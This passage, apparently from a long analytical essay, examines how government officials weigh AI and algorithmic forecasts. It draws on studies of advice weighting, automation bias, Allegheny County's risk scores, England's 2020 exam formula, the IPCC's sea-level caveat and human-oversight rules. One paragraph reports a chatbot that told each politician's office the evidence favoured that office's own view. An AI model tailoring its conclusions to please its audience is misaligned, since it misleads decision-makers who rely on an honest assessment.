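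His doubt is reasonable, since a record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting unprecedented treaties. He also notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did, as with the mathematics Olympiad. His doubt is a reason to trust both the AI's estimate and one's own less, but not to think that 1% is too low, because a forecaster facing unfamiliar questions could err in either direction. Agreement between the two systems adds little evidence, since they may share the same weakness.

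An official in the same position might do better to ask whether the decision depends on the exact figure. A campaign for a treaty could be worth funding even at a forecast of 1% if the treaty would do enough good. If the campaign is only worth funding at 20%, the official needs a positive argument for 20%.

### Experts who discount advice

Psychologists measure reliance with a "weight on advice". People first give their own estimate, then see the advice and give a final one. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

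In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that most people are not especially suspicious of algorithms. When 215 people forecast the chart positions of songs, they gave a weight of 0.37 to advice they thought came from an algorithm and 0.21 to identical advice they thought came from other people. In another task, where participants chose whose estimate would decide their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

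In one study, 70 national-security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, and 301 members of the public estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, including whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic than to advice labelled as human. The professionals heavily discounted both. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the public was more accurate when it was labelled as algorithmic.

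Three forecasts is a small sample, and the advice was poor on one of them, giving only a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. One did so two days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice could have made a person's forecast more accurate on that question. The experiment is still a warning, because whatever the professionals knew about security did not make up for discarding the advice.

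Even people who like algorithms tend to give them too little weight. In a further experiment by Logg and colleagues, the algorithm averaged 314 people's guesses, so participants should have dropped their own guesses almost entirely, but they gave the algorithm a weight of only 0.34. In the hospital example, a manager who gave the model that weight would have an average squared error of 16.7 on ordinary days, nearly double what they would get by copying the model. Their error would be smaller when the clinic was shut, but a fixed weight of 0.34 does better overall than 0.8 only if the model leaves out a factor that large on more than 18% of days.

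Overconfidence seems to explain much of why people under-use AI advice. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people checking facts with AI help under-used it more because they overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. If officials are similar, showing them their own past errors might help more than publishing further evidence of a model's accuracy, which would address distrust, the smaller cause.

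### Aversion and automation bias

Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who have watched a model err become less willing to use it, even when they have also seen it do better than a person. This algorithm aversion matters most for forecasts that officials can check often. A central bank sees its nowcast miss every quarter, while a ministry may wait years to learn whether a forecast of pension costs was right.

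Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow a system although they have, or could easily get, information that contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which they act on a mistaken recommendation. A factor missing from the model can lead to either. Officials relying on a flood model that has no data on a dam could fail to warn a town, or could order an evacuation when the dam operator has already made room for the water.

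De-Arteaga and colleagues also noticed that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as reading medical images or finding a fault in a machine, and algorithm aversion in forecasting. A careful person could discover the right answer to a diagnostic question, but nobody can look up next year's unemployment. Every forecaster will sometimes be wrong, so people can always find past errors to hold against a model. That would suggest that officials are more likely to reject good forecasts than to follow bad ones. But complex tasks and time pressure, which are both common in policy offices, seem to increase automation bias.

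### The same weight in every case

People who discount the model too much on average could still correct its omissions well if they discounted it more when it had left out something important. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people do this. They expected people to use what they call naïve advice weighting, which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's at about the same weight every time, whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks.

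In the 2022 draft, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had private information. They did tend to give the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction errors by 20% to 61%. With a constant weight, people follow the algorithm too closely when they have useful information and not closely enough when they don't. In the hospital example, the manager who kept the weight at 0.8 on the day of the closure made the first mistake.

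The draft also reports that telling participants which factors the algorithm used, without showing how it worked, reduced their errors by 25%. In a further treatment, participants were told to stop averaging and to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, as in adding five patients to the model's forecast. This reduced errors by 34%.

Showing people how a model works doesn't always help them use it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants, who predicted the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some saw the model's inputs and the weight given to each one, while others saw only the output. Those who saw the inputs and weights were better at guessing what a simple version of the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions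 more closely when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

These results are compatible because a person needs to know what the model lacks to correct an omission. A short list of inputs shows this directly, while a table of weights shows how the model uses the inputs it has. For a language-model forecaster, the closest equivalent to the list is probably a log of its searches and sources, but a log with hundreds of sources might overload people in the same way as the table.

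### When the person and the model know the same things

The best weight of 0.8 assumed that the manager's errors were independent of the model's. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the model becomes:

w = (36 − 18ρ)/(45 − 36ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, this is exactly 1, so the manager's forecast adds nothing on an ordinary day, though the manager might be very useful on the day the clinic shuts.

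In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) considered people who don't know how accurate the AI is, as is usual for an official with a new system. If the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, and the AI is known to have at least some minimum level of skill, the person can find a rule for using the AI that is sure to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the person can be sure of a benefit only if their own forecasts are poor enough and the AI's are good enough. Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with language models' errors on forecasting and social-science questions and found a positive correlation. Prompts such as telling the model to concentrate on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

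Part of that correlation may come from events that surprised everyone. A positive correlation makes the guarantee harder to get, but AI advice can still be useful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, likewise argue that the value of the advice depends on what it adds to what the person already knows, and that people may combine the two badly. For example, if an official and an AI forecaster have read the same newspaper report, and the official takes the AI's agreement as confirmation, the official has counted the report twice.

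Radiologists seem to give an AI's information too little weight and to ignore its overlap with their own. An early abstract of a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), reported both errors. In the current version of the study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

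The early abstract suggested giving each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to both. Agarwal and Moehring similarly found that the best fact-checking policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the rest to people. Dividing cases this way could work badly when the main worry is an omitted factor. If a model leaves out the clinic, nothing lowers its confidence on the day the clinic shuts, so the cases that most need a person would often be automated.

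### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that workers can resist a wrong prediction comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from government records, reflecting the risk that a child would be taken into care or reported again. If the predicted risk of being taken into care was in the top band, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

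The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with staff's decisions on 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, some from before the tool was introduced.

Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest, so caution alone does not explain the extra investigations.

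When scores were too high, the investigation rate was clearly different only at the top of the scale. Staff investigated 66% of all reports in the top band and 57% of those the tool had placed there by mistake, a modest gap. Some of the 57% may have deserved a visit because of what the caller said, but needing the supervisor's approval to drop a report probably also discouraged staff from doing so.

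These figures don't prove that staff noticed anything wrong with the scores. Staff would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases if they had averaged the score with their own opinion of the file, giving the score the same weight every time. But among reports that belonged in the top band, staff investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the displayed risk of care was more than 12 points too low. That is harder to explain by averaging. Staff seem to have relied on something other than the score, at least for the most serious cases.

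De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Staff heard the call and could open the records behind the score, where the correct family history was still visible. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and workers hired since might not do as well. The scores came without explanations, which may have encouraged staff to consult the records. The study examined past decisions, so it couldn't test which of these reasons mattered. Most of the errors were also small.

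### Advisers, admissions officers and judges

In a randomised field experiment at a selective American university, showing admissions officers a more favourable model score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant. The models were equally accurate, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

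That protected applicants from an arbitrary choice between models, but it doesn't show that the officers were good at correcting errors. Both models had learned from the university's past admissions decisions, and the officers read the whole application, including essays and letters that the models lacked. They may therefore have learned nothing new from the score. An official who gets an AI forecast of next year's grain imports has no comparable file to read first, and might be swayed far more.

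Some evidence suggests that professionals use information that models lack. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied the Georgia State University advising programme that had raised graduation rates. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, the study estimated that advisers had plausibly used information from outside the algorithm to choose about two-thirds of their interventions. This doesn't establish that their choices were better than the algorithm's would have been. Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

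Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when this helps. This is hard to judge partly because a judge can depart from a recommendation without disputing the forecast. In Virginia, judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores. They may have accepted that these defendants were likely to reoffend but thought them less to blame. Likewise, a minister who funds a flood barrier despite a low forecast risk may care more about the worst case. Counting such decisions as overrides of the forecast would make people look worse at forecasting than they are.

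### Following the advice one already agrees with

People may also be selective about which advice they follow. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments with 605 to 1,345 participants each. Participants overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it, so the study did not find automation bias. But they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, a pattern the paper calls selective adherence.

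The third experiment used civil servants, who did not show selective adherence. It took place in the Netherlands shortly after a scandal in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. The result is encouraging about those civil servants at that time, but it may not hold for officials elsewhere.

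In practice, people can also override algorithms unevenly. Lee and colleagues describe research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff judgment narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated to 9%. The gap would have been 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

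In policy work, the equivalent danger is probably political. A finance ministry could accept a growth forecast that supports its budget and look for missing factors only when a forecast doesn't. Even if every objection it raised were correct, the forecasts it used would still be too favourable overall. Alexander's rejection of the treaty forecast illustrates how easily this can happen, even to someone watching for it. No experiment described here tests this danger directly.

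### From single cases to policy forecasts

There seems to be no published experiment in which officials received a language-model forecast and knew a relevant fact that the model had missed. Most of the evidence comes from decisions about one person or product at a time, which are in several ways easier than a national forecast.

The Allegheny staff had the correct family history on their own screens and knew from long experience what it meant. The radiologists' patient information and the demand forecasters' private information were also facts about the particular case. People seem able to use such facts when they know that the model lacks them and understand their effect. None of these studies shows that people can sense an omission when they have no such fact. An official with a forecast of hospital demand may have no records that would reveal the missing factor, and may never have seen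 its effects.

Officials' response to a forecast may also depend on how regularly they receive forecasts and on their experience with the system. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to be consistent might ignore such a score but use one provided in every case. The paper also proposes that people follow a system less when it raises many alarms or when they have seen it make mistakes. It explores these models of behaviour by simulation with the trial's data, so the size of the effects is uncertain. If the models are right, a short pilot with five AI forecasts would be a poor guide to how a ministry's staff will treat forecasts after receiving hundreds of them.

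Learning from experience is also much slower. Suppose 40% of an official's flags are correct, well above the 27% at which overriding becomes worthwhile in the hospital example. The official would need nearly 50 flagged cases to be reasonably sure that the true share wasn't 27%. A hotline or a hospital could collect that many within months, but an official who flags four national forecasts a year would need about twelve years, and by then the ministry would probably have replaced the model several times. Pooling a whole department's flags would be faster, but a good average could hide large differences in how often individual officials were right.

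## How warnings and local knowledge are lost inside institutions

An official who notices that the model has left out a factor still has to get that warning to the person who makes the decision. In a large ministry, the warning usually passes through several people, and each shortens it.

Suppose an AI model forecasts 40,000 applications for emergency housing next winter, with a range of 30,000 to 60,000. The analyst adds a note that the model leaves out a pending court case that could make many more families eligible. The head of the unit cuts the note to a paragraph, a director moves the figure into a table with a dozen others, and the minister's office writes "40,000 expected" in the briefing. They all have good reason to shorten the material, since a minister can't read every analyst's note. But if each person who receives the warning has a 70% chance of passing it on, the chance that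 it reaches the minister is 0.7³, or about 34%. Keeping only the range doesn't solve this, because the range also leaves out the court case, and the minister will probably take 60,000 for the worst case.

Officials also lose information when they turn numbers into words. Harvard Kennedy School's *how should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) describes a June 2026 panel at which the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. He added that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give a number, because it can turn out wrong.

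*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that language models now summarise ministers' briefings in Britain. In a small test described in AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, researchers asked a chatbot to answer emails from two German politicians' offices about AI regulation. Both emails asked for an evidence-based view, but each hinted at the politician's own position. The chatbot told the centre-left office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right office that it favoured caution, both with "medium confidence". This didn't happen in every test. If models summarise forecasts in the same way, they could drop a caveat for a minister who likes the forecast and keep it for one who dislikes it.

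### Objections from the front line

Local knowledge has to travel in the other direction, and institutions often have no form or meeting for passing it on. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) gives a costly British example. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. It handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and tied their pay to results. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits and went ahead without a pilot, over the objections of probation staff.

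The staff worked with reoffending data that take two years to arrive, and nobody can trace a change in the data to one company. This mattered a great deal to the forecast, and it meant the ministry was paying for something it couldn't measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

Gilbert thinks anybody working in the field could have explained why the scheme would fail, but that is easier to say afterwards, and she wasn't in government at the time. The Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model couldn't work, but the contracts were already running. Staff also had a stake in the outcome because the reform moved many of their jobs to private employers, so the ministry could dismiss a correct objection as self-interest. Officials can dismiss most local knowledge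 this way, since the people who have it usually work in the service that the policy would change.

### The IPCC's sea-level range

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099. The figures came from physics-based models and covered six emissions scenarios. The IPCC warned in the table's heading that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

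The IPCC knew that its sea-level projections left out any further speed-up in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. Some of the glaciers that drain the two ice sheets had recently sped up, but scientists had no accepted theory of how far this would go. The models therefore kept ice flow at the rates seen between 1993 and 2003. As an illustration, the IPCC calculated that if this flow grew in step with warming, the upper ends of its projected ranges for sea-level rise would increase by 10 to 20 cm. It added that it couldn't rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

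A reader who skipped the heading could easily have concluded that the outlook had improved, because the top of the IPCC's range had fallen from 88 cm in 2001 to 59 cm. Most of that drop came from a different treatment of uncertainty and a slightly earlier end date.

However, several planning bodies that documented their reasoning did take the warning into account:

- The Dutch Delta Committee, which advised on flood defences, commissioned its own estimates in 2008 and planned for 65 cm to 1.3 m by 2100, including sinking land.
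- The US Army Corps of Engineers told its engineers in 2009 to consider a rise of up to 1.5 m. It explained that this went beyond the IPCC's figures to allow for rapid loss of ice.
- The Australian state of New South Wales took the IPCC's 59 cm in 2009, added 20 cm for ice and 14 cm for regional differences, and rounded the total down to 90 cm.

So the IPCC's omission did not mislead planners everywhere, contrary to the popular account. But these three bodies had scientists they could consult, and a small coastal council that copied 59 cm into a plan would have left much less of a record.

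The Australian sum also shows how a caveat can be lost even when someone acts on it. The IPCC's 20 cm rested on one assumption, and the IPCC had said the true figure could be larger. Once New South Wales had added it in, an engineer who received "90 cm" could not tell that part of the total was a placeholder. The 90 cm estimate held up fairly well at first. In 2013 the IPCC included rapid changes in ice flow and gave a likely range of 26 to 82 cm for the end of the century, although it used different dates and definitions. By 2021 it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 with very high emissions.

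### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for two things for each A-level pupil (A levels are the exams that decide university places): the grade the pupil would probably have got, and the pupil's rank among classmates in the subject. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, so for most classes it used a formula in place of them. The formula wasn't AI, but it predicted results from past data in much the same way. For each grade, it set the share of a school's pupils who should receive it:

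share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the previous three years, q is the share that national patterns would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils, p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils, and r is the fraction of pupils with earlier results on file. Ofqual then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

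Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where nobody has earned an A*, the top grade, in three years. This year's class is a little stronger, so q is 6% and p is 4%, and r is 0.9. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%. In a class of 20, that is about a third of one A*, so the best pupil probably gets an A.

A pupil's teacher might know that she had won a national chemistry prize, or that illness had lowered her earlier exam results. The teacher could use those facts to rank her first, but no fact about one pupil could change how many top grades the school received. The formula used pupils' earlier results only to adjust the figures for the class as a whole.

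On 13 August, Ofqual's grades were lower than the teachers' in 39.1% of cases and higher in 2.2%. Most cuts were by one grade, and 3.5% of all grades fell by two or more. The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives.

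The appeals process gave pupils little help. A school could appeal if Ofqual had used the wrong data, but a pupil couldn't appeal on the ground that the teacher had better evidence. The government promised at the last minute to accept results from mock exams. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and suspended them within hours. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026), a report on a talk by Gilbert, describes the street protests and the criticism that Ofqual had been unclear about the model's limits and about appeals. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government and Ofqual gave every pupil the teacher's grade unless the formula's grade was higher.

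The formula did keep grades close to the previous year's. It awarded A or A* to about 28% of entries, up from 25%, while the teachers' grades raised the share to about 38%. Teachers had been too generous on average, so the reversal replaced many of the formula's reasonable predictions along with its unfair ones, and left universities with more qualified applicants than they had planned for. Nobody can know how many individual grades the formula got wrong, because the pupils never sat the exams. Ofqual's tests on 2019 results probably overstated the formula's accuracy, because they ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, which are more reliable than teachers' estimates. If schools had been able to submit evidence about exceptional pupils before results day, Ofqual might have corrected the worst cases and kept the formula's other grades.

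### Why a reviewer may not help

Governments usually respond to such failures by requiring a person to review the algorithm's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do this job. In his view, the policies make matters worse because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the reviewer, and front-line staff then take the blame for its mistakes.

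Lack of time is part of the problem. The Ford School (2025) quotes Green as telling the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases. A reviewer might check a forecast's arithmetic in ten minutes, but would have to phone people to find out whether it leaves out a court ruling or a steel shortage. A reviewer who gets only the forecast and its summary also has nothing to compare them with. In the housing example, a reviewer in the minister's office could not learn about the court case from the words "40,000 expected".

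A reviewer's own incentives can also suppress warnings. In the earlier hospital example, replacing the model's forecast with the manager's was worthwhile if more than 27% of the manager's flags were real. Suppose the manager's superiors blame a mistaken override five times as heavily as a failure to correct the model. A manager protecting their own career would then override only when at least 83% sure (five chances in six). When the manager's confidence is between 27% and 83%, they have a reason to stay silent even though speaking up would help the hospital.

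*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly argues that deadlines, productivity targets and approval from above can make it rational for people in public offices to go along with the system. Spatola also reports from his own experiments that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. If that carries over to ministries, a model whose forecasts are right for two years could leave its reviewers less able to notice its first serious omission.

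Some forecasts that need review never reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small experiment with one model on one classification task, found that the way an agency sets up the system can affect which outputs reviewers see. It didn't test whether reviewers would have caught any problems. An agency that sends only low-confidence forecasts for review would miss most omissions, because omissions like that of the closed clinic don't lower the model's confidence.

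### When review works

Defenders of review can reply that these are faults in how agencies organise review. Call workers in Allegheny County had their own information and the authority to investigate regardless of the risk score, and they often resisted scores that were too low.

Research on bail supports both following an algorithm and letting judges override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) that used the random assignment of cases to judges to examine these overrides. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better. They seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate,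 but that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge.

So a reviewer can add something, but letting every reviewer override the model would mostly do harm if ministries resemble those courts. It would be better to give that power to people who have shown that they know things the model doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling reviewers plainly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't damage their careers. These are sensible proposals, and the training cases would also let a ministry see which reviewers catch errors.

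All of this evidence is indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either tests artificial tasks or is conceptual. This weakens the pessimists' and optimists' cases about equally.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rule on human oversight, but it would not cover most policy forecasts. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

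These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

The list in Annex III mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit or a visa. It includes systems that grade students, so it would cover an AI version of Ofqual's formula. It normally would not cover a forecast of GDP or national hospital demand, even if billions of euros depended on the forecast. Exceptions include a forecast built into the safety controls of an electricity grid.

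Britain has guidance that does cover forecasts, but it isn't law. The Treasury published the Aqua Book, its guide to quality in government analysis, in 2015, three years after errors in a transport department model forced ministers to cancel the award of a major rail franchise. The 2015 edition says that analysts should explain the uncertainty and limitations of their work, and that the officials who commission it should understand them. In the housing example, the analyst had followed this advice. The people who later left out the court case were neither the analyst nor the commissioner.

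Newer guidance on AI is vaguer about what a reviewer should do. AlgorithmWatch points out that the UK's AI Playbook asks for "meaningful human control" and tells officials to validate AI output, but assumes officials can tell which parts the AI contributed. AlgorithmWatch prefers a Swiss rule that officials must always be able to justify a decision based on generative AI. Green would go further by requiring an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show evidence that its reviewers can do their job and then win public approval. That seems excessive for a quarterly nowcast, but it would be reasonable for a system that influences who gets housing.

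### The value of making the forecast

A ministry that gets its forecasts from an AI may also lose the benefits of making them itself. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Harford argues that making a forecast is often as useful as having one. He compares it to writing an essay, where someone who prompts a language model may get an excellent text but misses the thinking that drafting requires. A good scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think about what could happen. Harford concludes that we should think hard before handing the task entirely to machines.

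If he is right, this matters for omitted factors, because a meeting to build a forecast is one of the few occasions when the person who knows about the court case might meet the person who decides. But his evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes finding that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, which is good but isn't evidence of better policy. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that nobody can point to decisions that forecasting has demonstrably improved. The same complaint applies to AI forecasts.

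Gilbert, who used to work on data science in Downing Street and now works on AI at the Tony Blair Institute, describes a process far from Harford's ideal. She writes that more than once she watched four men from the same school settle a policy overnight, over pizza and beer. In her talk, according to Pignataro, she also recalled policy experts dismissing her data models. She thinks failure almost always happens because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws. An AI that asked awkward questions during those overnight sessions would be a clear improvement.

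In RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a language model played "virtual stakeholders" who criticised a draft policy and suggested changes over several rounds. The resulting plan to reduce violent crime was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one the model wrote in a single attempt. The pilot was very small, and RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

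A virtual probation officer might well have pointed out in 2014 that reoffending data arrive two years late, which was widely known, but it couldn't have had the local knowledge that a particular office was about to lose half its staff. The probation reform also doesn't quite fit Gilbert's diagnosis, because real probation officers did object and the ministry went ahead anyway. The ministry could have ignored an AI's objections just as easily.

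Harford's argument is therefore strongest where the exercise includes people from the front line and someone with the power to change the plan. The four men in Downing Street would have lost little by asking an AI, but a ministry that already consults its local offices could lose much if it stopped because the AI's forecasts were as accurate as its own. It could keep most of the benefit of both consultation and the AI by asking those offices for their own forecasts and reasons before anyone sees the AI's, and by sending the reasons to the minister with the forecast.

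## Testing whether a factor someone can name is missing

Once someone names a factor that a forecast may have left out, such as the court case in the housing example, the ministry can test whether it is missing before changing the forecast. The ministry should start by checking its own past forecasts, because that test takes the least work. The other tests need forecasts from people, a study of the policy's effect, or an AI forecaster that the ministry can run many times.

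### Checking past errors

To run this test, the ministry needs its past forecasts without later revisions, the outcomes, and a record of the suspected factor over the same period. It subtracts each forecast from the outcome and checks whether the errors differ between periods when the factor was high and periods when it was low.

In the earlier hospital example, a model forecast extra admissions from temperature alone, although each hour of power cuts added three admissions. The ministry can sort past days into those with more power cuts than usual for that temperature and those with fewer. On average, admissions would be almost 5 above the forecast in the first group and almost 5 below it in the second. With only ten days in each group, the gap between the groups would be about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it would be unlikely to be luck.

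The words "for that temperature" matter because, if the ministry sorted days by power cuts alone, the first group would contain mostly hot days. The model already allows for the power cuts that usually come with heat, so the gap would come out smaller and the ministry might miss it.

When the forecasts are probabilities, the ministry compares their average with how often the event happened. Suppose an AI forecaster gave 40 construction projects with late supplies an average 80% chance of finishing on time, and 24 of them (60%) did. The 20-point gap is about three times its standard error, which suggests that the system gives late supplies too little weight.

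The ministry should also break the errors down by place, group and period, because an average error of zero can hide a forecast that is too high in cities and too low in villages. A breakdown by period would have quickly revealed the effect of strengthening the power grid. After that change, forecasts for very hot days were 15 admissions too high on average, and about five such days would be enough to notice the error.

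Breaking errors down by place matters most for a model the ministry bought. The Epic Sepsis Model did badly in an outside test, but Liu and colleagues also cite a sepsis warning system that worked at a second location. A hospital can find out which of the two its system resembles by checking the system's errors on the hospital's own patients.

This test has several weaknesses:

- The ministry may have too few forecasts. The Czech nowcast has at most fifteen quarters of errors, averaging 0.22 percentage points. If the bank divided them into quarters with and without some factor, the two groups' average errors would have to differ by about 0.3 points to stand out from chance.
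- Someone who checks enough factors will find one. If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks important is 64%. The analyst should write down the factor and the comparison before looking at the errors.
- Officials may have acted on the forecast, as in the epidemic example, so an error may reflect their success and not a missing factor.

Often nobody has recorded the factor, which may be why the model lacks it. The ministry may still have forecasts from people who knew about it.

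### Comparing the model with a rival forecast

A test of forecast encompassing shows whether a rival forecast, perhaps from a local manager, contains information that the model's forecast lacks. It needs both forecasts and the outcome for a series of past cases. An analyst then finds the value of λ that best fits this equation:

outcome − model's forecast = λ × (rival's forecast − model's forecast) + remaining error

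If the manager's forecast adds no useful information, the gap between the two forecasts will not help to predict the model's error, and λ will be close to zero. If admissions tend to exceed the model's forecast on days when the manager's forecast is higher, λ will be positive. λ is also the weight that the manager's forecast should get in an average of the two.

For the hospital manager in the earlier example, λ is 0.2 if the manager's errors are independent of the model's, and zero if the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.5. Comparing average accuracy would give the same result in both cases, so it can't replace this test.

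If the errors are independent, the standard error of λ is about 0.4/√n, where n is the number of days. Sixteen days would give a standard error of 0.1, just enough to tell a λ of 0.2 from zero. The test could take much longer at the Czech bank. Its economists and its model have almost equal average errors, so λ would be about 0.5. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, fifteen quarters would leave a standard error of almost 0.4, too large for the bank to tell whether the economists added anything.

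The simple equation can give credit to a rival who knows nothing. Suppose the model overreacts, so that its forecasts are always 1.5 times as far from the seasonal norm as they should be. A rival who forecasts the norm every day would get a λ of one third, because moving towards the norm corrects the overreaction. The usual remedy is to estimate a fuller equation:

outcome = a + b × model's forecast + λ × rival's forecast + remaining error

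Here b corrects the overreaction, so a rival who always forecasts the norm gets no credit. Even then, a positive λ may mean that the model had the information and used it badly. The ministry would want to correct that too, but asking for more data wouldn't help.

The rival must record a forecast before seeing the model's. Suppose a manager knows that a clinic will be shut tomorrow but sees the model's number first and copies it, because models usually do better. The gap between the two forecasts is then zero, and the record looks the same as if the manager had known nothing. A manager who departs from the model may be doing so because the number looks high, for example, and not because they know something. Both forecasts should also be made at the same time, since a rival who forecasts a day later has an extra day of news. The Czech bank's comparison met this second condition but probably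 not the first.

A positive λ shows that the rival forecast contains information the model lacks, but it doesn't identify that information. If managers write a one-line reason beside each forecast, the analyst can look for a reason that recurs on the days when they beat the model. The test is also poor at detecting rare factors. A manager whose only advantage is hearing about clinic closures might have nothing to add on 95% of days. In that case, λ would be small even though the manager's knowledge mattered a great deal on the other 5%.

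### Swapping people's predictions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test that does not assume people's knowledge affects their forecasts in a straight-line way. It asks whether people's predictions contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. They start from a simple model:

Y = X + U + noise

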